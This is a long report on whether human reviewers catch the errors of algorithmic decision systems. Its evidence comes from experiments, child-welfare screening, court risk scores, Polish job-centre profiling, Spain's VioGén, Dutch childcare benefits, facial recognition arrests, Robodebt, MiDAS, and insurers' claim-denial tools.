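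The researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers under a time limit and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. They used the results to train simple statistical models to predict who would do well. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

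One group of professionals had no AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two versions equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. They didn't follow either very much. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55%, and choosing randomly between the two applicants would match the advice half the time. In March 2024 the European Commission (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and in January 2025 the European Commission (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its programmers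 had made it fair. Both descriptions are accurate, despite seeming contradictory, because the advice had about the same weak influence in both groups.

Even a weak influence changed who participants chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also made them discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, because participants kept favouring the applicants they already preferred.

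Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. They ignored much of the useful advice, yet their decisions still reflected some of the discrimination. This counts against the idea that overseers protect people as long as they don't defer blindly.

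The stakes in the test were also small. Participants typically earned a few euros, and the "applicants" had done sums rather than a real job. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described how they work in practice. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines over fairness. They also wanted clearer rules on when to override an AI, and complained that they don't learn whether their decisions were right.

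Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington reported a similar influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment on screening job applications. They used simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of one race. Participants who saw no recommendations or unbiased ones treated the racial groups about equally, while those who saw biased recommendations shifted towards the favoured group.

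Selective acceptance is harder to establish. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments on public-sector decisions that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

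Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the selective pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They ran this test shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and they suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but civil servants could also differ from the general public in other ways. The comparison with human experts is also limited, because people might rely too heavily on official-looking advice from any source, and an experiment with this design would not detect that.

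### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that turns a family's official records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in care, it marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

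For a time, the software misread some inputs, for instance counting past events as zero, and gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the software was introduced, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the software had set the score too low, and only around 30% of the rest. They couldn't have known about the fault from the score, so they must have recognized the danger from other information. The investigations suggest they were right, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited. Even a high-risk family whose score was more than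 12 points too low was as likely to be investigated as one with the correct score.

Call workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of these false alarms, although each rejection meant going to a supervisor. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw little sign that workers noticed when a score was too high. Caution could explain the difference, since missing a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit.

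The call workers used the software's scores. The share of the highest-risk families that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the software was introduced. They also disagreed with the score more often when it was wrong, which is close to what a legislator would want from a human overseer.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the software should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. Most of the miscalculations were small. Because the county hadn't planned this as an experiment, the researchers couldn't test why workers did so well. They think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the original records, that they had learned the job before the software existed, and that they had the authority to disagree.

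### Judges and risk scores

American courts have used risk scores for years to help judges decide whom to release before trial or how long to imprison someone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the available studies that judges have not let the software decide for them, as critics feared. Judges often override the scores, and a 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia found that the influence of automated recommendations declined over time.

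The most rigorous test is a randomised field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses nine facts about a defendant to predict whether he will miss court or commit another crime. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges received the score in only some of them. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in judging who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those in cases without it.

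The 70% agreement rate doesn't measure the score's influence, because a judge may agree with a recommendation she would have reached by herself. The lack of a difference in errors is more informative. It suggests that the score neither helped nor harmed judges much, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting a bad score. Judges who pay little attention to the score can't over-rely on it either, and they are hardly overseeing it.

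Some judges seem to override algorithms well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority made better release decisions than the algorithm. These judges gave more weight to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, which they could find in the case reports. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misbehavior. In the Virginia study, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants, which the reviewers think may reflect the judges' own bias. The record of an override does not show whether the judge corrected an error or introduced a prejudice.

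It is also hard to tell which of the two has happened. If a judge jails someone whom the score rated as safe, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. Similarly, the benefits agency will hear mostly about payments it wrongly stopped, because a claimant who loses her payment may appeal, but one whose payment wrongly continues has no reason to complain.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not do a systematic search, and nearly all their evidence comes from the United States. Judges are also unusual reviewers because they have more status and independence than caseworkers and much less need to explain to a manager why they disagreed with a computer.

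### What could explain the difference

How well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes probably depends most on their access to independent information. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw only facts about applicants that the generic AI also had, so they could improve on its decisions only by weighing the same facts better. The hotline workers heard the caller and could open the records that the software had misread. The judges who beat the algorithm used details from the case reports that the algorithm didn't have.

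This also limits how far the hotline result applies to other errors. The software had garbled information that was correct in the county's database, so a worker who checked there could spot the error. A similar check wouldn't catch the misfiled hospital letter, because caseworker-218 and the agent open the same file.

The bird pictures suggest that skill matters too, since participants had no more information than the AI but were better at recognising birds. The evidence is mixed on whether experts on familiar tasks are less prone to automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 studies and found conflicting results on whether experts show this bias, even when the systems worked in similar ways. They also note that experts can often decide from the raw data and depend less on the machine's explanations.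 Expertise probably helps when the expert could have made the decision without the machine, and helps much less when she has come to rely on its summary.

Some tasks are also harder to check than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias have mostly involved diagnosis, in aircraft cockpits or hospitals, where someone could in principle establish the facts. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly involved forecasts, such as who will be arrested again. With a forecast, even a perfect reviewer can't be certain the machine is wrong, and people may feel freer to follow their own opinion. This could explain part of the difference between judges who ignore scores and pilots who trust their instruments. Whether a claimant is in hospital is a fact someone can establish, so the pilots are probably the better comparison for caseworker-218.

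Finally, researchers have measured different things. Some count how often people agree with the machine, others how often they agree with it when it is wrong, and others only the final result. The Joint Research Centre's participants would pass a test for automation bias but fail one for discrimination. In Gaube and colleagues' account, detecting errors depends on how visible they are, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether she can do anything about them, none of which an agreement rate measures.

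Almost all of the workplace evidence comes from older kinds of software. The hotline tool and the courts' risk scores are statistical formulas that produce a number or a category, and even the 2023 experiment in Italy and Germany used a conventional prediction model. The benefits agent writes a paragraph explaining why the payment should stop. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure how such an explanation would have affected the hotline workers. It might have exposed the fault by showing the wrong inputs, or satisfied the workers and kept them from opening the records.

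The pooled results don't settle whether explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using generative AI outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI gave explanations, but they caution that the link may not be causal. Explanations could help people accept correct advice without making them any better at noticing when a well-written paragraph has left out a hospital letter.

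## Where did human review in government become a rubber stamp?

The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County disagreed with their software more often when it was wrong. Other government reviewers could also disagree with theirs but hardly ever did. The most detailed record comes from Poland, where the labour ministry found that job-centre staff changed the computer's classification of an unemployed person in about one in 170 cases.

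### Poland's job centres

In May 2014, Poland began sorting everyone who registered as unemployed into one of three "profiles of assistance". Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (2018) described the procedure. The software filled in the first eight items of a 24-item questionnaire from registration data such as age, sex, education and time out of work. A client counsellor at the job centre interviewed the person and chose the other answers from fixed lists. The software scored the answers on how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work, and the two totals determined the profile.

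A person could then apply only for the kinds of help attached to their profile. About 70% of people were in profile II, which covered most kinds of help, including training. About 30% were in profile III, which was for people the state considered hardest to employ. They were officially allowed to join special programmes, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that job centres rarely ran any. Most people in profile III therefore got no help.

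The counsellor could choose a different profile from the one the software proposed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, researchers at the University of Warsaw, cite ministry data showing that counsellors did this in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar figure, just under 1 in 100.

Disagreeing with the software took effort and carried some risk. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a detailed justification into the system, where the ministry could inspect it. Counsellors didn't have to justify leaving a profile as it was. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

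Counsellors were severely short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each answer the counsellor had to enter. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions at all.

In its training material, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. The ministry worried that unemployed people would lie to get help, so it advised counsellors not to show them the list of possible answers. Counsellors who followed this advice would have been looking for people who had lied, and would have had less reason to look for errors in the software's profiling.

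Counsellors still had a lot of influence, because they chose most of the answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness or a criminal record, although both came up repeatedly in interviews. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Staff at the same job centre also said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. The ministry's override figures don't include choices counsellors made while entering answers.

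People had no separate right to appeal their profile, and some of those the researchers interviewed didn't know they had been profiled. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the system and found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, according to AlgorithmWatch. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

The country's human rights commissioner challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. It struck down the provision that let a minister decide what personal data the tool would use, because parliament should have settled this in the statute. It found the lack of a separate appeal constitutional. The tribunal did not decide whether the counsellors' review had been real. The ruling ended the scheme, and the government moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

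Practice varied widely among the 35 job centres from which the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected data in 2015. Counsellors in some centres changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while those in others almost never did, or did so only if the unemployed person asked in writing. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal noted large differences even between offices with similar numbers of clients. All the offices used the same program with the same warning, so the software's design can't fully explain the differences. Local management probably accounts for much of the rest.

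### Spain's domestic-violence scores

Since 2007, Spain's interior ministry has used the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. A police officer interviews her and fills in a questionnaire, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Her police protection depends on the level.

Officers can change the risk level that Viogén assigns, and they are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. Officials told the New York Times that officers accept about 95% of the scores, according to its investigation, which appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas, which audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that an algorithm is in effect making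 the decision. Eticas reverse engineered the system from outside because the ministry had not taken up its offers of a free internal audit.

A score that is too low can do great harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, according to government figures. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk.

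Those 55 deaths don't prove that the scores are worthless. VioGén gives a large share of women one of the two lowest levels, so many of the killings would fall there even if the software ranked women fairly well. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level have reported further harm. The rates are at least in the right order, but 14% is high for a group the police treat as low risk.

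The public figures also don't show how often officers ignored evidence that should have led them to raise a score. Officers meet the woman in person, so they should often know things the questionnaire leaves out. But an officer who keeps a low score can point to the software if things go wrong, while one who raises it creates more work for colleagues. That could discourage officers from raising scores, although neither The Star nor Eticas measured whether it does. Most women are poorly placed to object because, according to Eticas, only 35% know their risk score.

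In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, which dropped the "negligible" risk level, so every woman with an open case now counts as at least low risk. This raises the minimum protection without relying on officers to catch wrong scores, but it gives them no new reason to question a "low" that should have been "high".

### How much can an override rate prove?

Reviewers who catch every error can have the same acceptance rate as reviewers who catch none, so the Polish and Spanish figures, often cited as evidence of a rubber stamp, don't by themselves show one. Suppose VioGén scores 1,000 women and gets 50 of the scores wrong. Officers who correct exactly those 50 accept 95% of the scores, and so do officers who miss all 50 and wrongly change 50 correct ones.

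An override rate does set an upper limit, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of results they change. If they change a share r of all results and a share e of all results are wrong, then

share of errors caught ≤ r ÷ e.

The limit can't exceed 100%, and reviewers reach it only if every change they make fixes an error. For the two countries it works out as follows:

| Share of results that are wrong | Most errors caught at Poland's rate (0.58%) | Most errors caught at Spain's rate (5%) |
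| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 25% |

The Polish figure is therefore much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the Spanish one. Counsellors could have caught every error only if the software was wrong in fewer than 1 in 170 cases, which is hard to believe of a tool that relied on five-minute interviews and couldn't record that someone was homeless. The Spanish rate could reflect good review if about 5% of scores were wrong, or poor review if 20% were.

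Neither country has a reliable error rate to put into the formula. The Polish ministry invented the profiles, so there was no independent fact to check them against. A VioGén score is a forecast, and police protection can change the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's score and she stays safe, the officer may have been right to raise it, or the original score may have been correct.

Override rates also don't capture all that people contribute. The Polish counsellors shaped the result by choosing the answers, and a Spanish officer who thinks a woman is in danger can record an ambiguous answer so that it raises her score. A national average can also hide large differences between reviewers. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, but 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. A high override rate wouldn't be reassuring either, since some of the Polish changes may have come from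 suspicion of the client.

A better test is whether reviewers disagree with the machine more often when it is wrong, as the Allegheny County screeners did. Without such a test, the case against the Polish review depends on the override rate, the short interviews, the on-screen warning and the reasons staff gave, which together are convincing. The public evidence on Spain is mostly the 95% figure and the deaths, which don't establish whether officers were checking.

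### Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands, officials did look into the cases that software sent them, sometimes for years, but they didn't know what they were looking for.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefit, used a model that gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. A high score meant the claim was more likely to be incorrect or fraudulent. An official then handled the file. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* reports that the model was a black box whose criteria even these officials didn't understand.

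An official who opens a file with a score of 0.9 and no explanation can only ask the parents to prove that everything is in order. A missing signature then seems to confirm the score, but even a complete set of papers doesn't refute it, because the problem might be in something she hasn't asked for yet. If she knew that a sudden rise in childcare hours had raised the score, she could find out that the mother had started a full-time job and close the file.

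In 2014, Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband had to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent the details, and the tax office asked for more documents.

The missing reasons also hid discrimination. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authorities' use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model's designers had built racial profiling into it. An official might have objected to a high score if "not a Dutch citizen" had been listed as a reason for it, but had no opportunity to when shown only a number such as 0.9.

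Part of the risk score came from officials' earlier suspicions. The tax authorities kept secret blacklists for two decades, recording both credible and unsubstantiated signs of fraud, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database. Being blacklisted raised a parent's risk score. An official could therefore see a score that looked objective but partly reflected another official's unproven suspicion from years earlier.

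Amnesty reported in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud, and that people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. Many had to repay years of benefits. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

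An override rate would be of little use here. The score flagged a case for investigation, so an official who asked for more documents was neither accepting nor rejecting a decision.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing the agency that arranged their childcare. The tax authorities, supported by the highest administrative court, also read the law as requiring parents to repay everything over small mistakes. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits service, advised her superiors that they had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Palmen had information that her colleagues lacked, but her superiors did not follow her advice and she had no authority to act on it herself.

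### Arrests after a facial recognition match

American detectives who use facial recognition usually have more freedom than a Polish counsellor and more information than a Dutch benefits official. A detective uploads a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera. The software returns possible matches from a database of photographs, and someone picks the most promising. Many police departments treat the result only as a lead, so the detective must find other evidence before making an arrest.

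In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that at least 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, according to the newspaper's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules on corroboration. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and in another they wrote that the software had let them "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database.

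The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, two of them previously unreported. In most cases the police had not collected basic information such as alibis, and they had ignored contradictory evidence, even DNA, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). These detectives could have refused to make the arrest. They could also have checked where the suspect had been that day, which takes much longer than a few minutes but is normal police work.

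NIST has tested facial recognition software for years, so the same summary goes too far when it says there has been "zero scientific testing" of these tools' reliability. But those tests measure how well a program compares photographs. A department's error rate also depends on the quality of the still, who chooses among the candidates and what the detective does next, and far less is known about those factors.

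Witnesses can make a false match look corroborated. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched a blurry still from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. Before the arrest, a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft picked him out of a set of photographs. Her choice added little, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the same video.

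An eyewitness who did see the crime can make the same mistake. The software searches millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's, so an innocent person it finds may resemble the culprit more than anyone the police would have found by other means, and he will stand out in a lineup. Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest someone or put him in a photo lineup based on a match alone.

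The Daily Record (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a woman from Tennessee spent about six months in jail after police in North Dakota used facial recognition to identify her as a bank fraud suspect. The case was later dismissed. The Fargo police department said it had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges. If so, it did more than many of the departments in the Post's investigation and still accused the wrong person. Extra steps help only if they can clear an innocent suspect, such as checking whether she had been in North Dakota at all.

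Nobody can calculate an override rate for these searches. Police often don't tell the accused or their lawyers that they used the software, so the eight known wrongful arrests are a minimum. There is also no public count of how often detectives doubted a match and didn't pursue it. The Post found that detectives in at least 15 departments skipped a required check, but not how common this is across the country.

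### Michigan and Australia removed the check

In two notorious failures of automated government, in Michigan and Australia, officials had largely removed the person who might have noticed the errors. Writers often cite both as failures of oversight, but they differ from cases where a human reviewer was present and merely approved the system's decisions.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. The state had cut spending after the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS compared claims with other records to look for signs of fraud in cases dating back as far as 2007. Until 7 August 2015, it could decide that a claimant had committed fraud without human review, and the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000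 residents this way, Government Technology reports.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a total of 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state re-examined some of these cases and determined that 93% of MiDAS's findings in them were wrong. That percentage applies only to the reviewed cases, not to all 53,633.

The agency also reviewed about 28,000 other fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The error rate was lower, though still significant. This is weak evidence that even limited human involvement helped, because the agency didn't divide the cases at random, and staff may have received the ones in which fraud was easier to establish.

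Some innocent people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015 the state unemployment agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The following spring, the state's Auditor General reported that the agency still needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them. Those affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

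Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Officials had known about such mismatches for years, and before Robodebt, staff had usually investigated them, for instance by asking an employer what it had paid and when. Robodebt left it to recipients to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

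For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits until June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. Someone who looked at her payslips would see the mistake at once.

A reviewer would have helped only if she could reject averaged income as evidence of a debt. If her instructions were to accept it when payslips were missing, she would have approved the same debts more slowly. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the agency was pursuing people for money they did not owe, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

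Through Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Some went without food, and some took their own lives. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

The government refunded debts or reduced them to zero, and in 2022 it also paid about A$112 million in compensation under an initial class action settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

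The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

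### The disputed reports on Israeli targeting

The most serious allegation of rubber-stamping concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

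The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Outsiders cannot see the records that would settle the dispute, such as how long analysts had a recommendation open, what else they consulted and how many recommendations they rejected. The officer may have described his own work accurately even if other units worked differently. The military may also be right about what its rules require of analysts, but the American arrests show how far practice can depart from rules. The allegation would be grave if true, but it is much less certain than the Polish or Michigan findings.

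### Four causes

The other six cases fall into four groups: there was no reviewer, or the reviewer lacked information, lacked time, or lacked the authority or incentive to disagree. Several cases have more than one cause.

| Case | Who could stop a wrong result? | Main cause | How good is the evidence for that cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS, until August 2015 | Often nobody before the accusation | No reviewer | Strong; the agency acknowledged it |
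| Robodebt | Usually only the recipient | No reviewer, and an unlawful rule | Strong; a royal commission investigated |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The official with the file | No information, and later no authority | Good, though strict repayment rules caused much of the harm |
| Polish profiling | The counsellor | No time, and little incentive | Strong; ministry figures and staff accounts agree |
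| US facial recognition | The detective | Little incentive | Fair; it is an inference from broken rules |
| VioGén | The police officer | Unclear | Weak; it rests mostly on the acceptance rate |

Each cause needs a different remedy. A Dutch official with twice as much time would probably have asked for twice as many documents. Seeing the reasons for each score might have helped her, but it would have been little help to a Polish counsellor who had four minutes and a warning on her screen.

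The American detectives are the strongest evidence that authority and access to evidence are not enough. Many of them could have met most of the legal tests of meaningful review on paper, and they worked under written rules that required them to corroborate a match. But someone else bore the consequences of a mistake. For the detective, an arrest moved the case forward, while rejecting a match meant more work and no suspect.

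In Poland too, disagreeing was riskier for the counsellor than agreeing. A counsellor who accepted a wrong profile would probably never hear about it, because the unemployed person had no separate appeal and might not know that the profile existed. But if she changed a profile, she left a signed explanation that her supervisors could find. The benefits agency in the running example could make the same mistake with good intentions. It might give caseworker-218 twenty minutes for each file instead of three, but require a written justification only when she refuses a suspension, so approving would still be easier.

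## Where did human review in companies become a rubber stamp?

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, took an average of 1.2 seconds over each claim they rejected through a system called PxDx, according to internal company documents that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. Counsellors in Polish job centres, by comparison, had about five minutes for each person they profiled. The Cigna doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, which amounts to about 100 hours of work. At three minutes per claim, the time caseworker-218 has for a benefits file, the work would have taken 15,000 hours.

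### How Cigna's doctors signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system uses a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim goes for denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

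The signature matters because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received a signed letter saying that his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency was not medically necessary. The medical director who signed it rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

Van Terheyden's test had confirmed a deficiency, so he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor apparently considered the records, so signing denials in batches wasn't the only problem.

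Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Three of them together rejected at least 264,000 claims in two months of early 2022, which would be most of the reported total if the figures cover the same period. ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna set a quota or punished slow doctors. It is also unclear how many claims PxDx approved or whether a doctor ever refused to sign a denial, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate an override rate.

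Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also said that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. That is true of the test the patient has already had, but the patient still has to pay for it. In one court filing, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In another, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

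Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that making doctors review each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine. This is a reasonable argument for automating the denials, but not for having a doctor sign them.

### What a judge has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that, under the plan's plain language, it is not enough for an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".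 He also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had behaved this way, because at that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. He did conclude that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna's medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none, and the patients offered no evidence against this. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' legal claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he let them try again.

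Two named patients remained in the case by August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were also giving evidence for a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class on 29 October and that the last written argument on that request be due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

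### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing-home stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns care that patients were still receiving. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the government's health coverage, mostly to people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient leaving hospital would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, based on a comparison with earlier patients.

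The families' lawsuit, filed in November 2023, accuses UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals", as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of therapy for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, and his family then paid for his care until he died about a year later.

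Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that month that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimate, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average, an extra day for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. The lawsuit alleges that staff who deviated from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal.

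UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that staff decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That could be true even if managers set the reported target, since the target would influence the staff who make the decisions.

The families also allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, and they call this the tool's error rate. But the figure covers only denials that were appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it can't be applied to everyone who accepted a denial.

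A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, the subcommittee partly blamed AI-based claims software for the increase among the largest insurers. The rate alone doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

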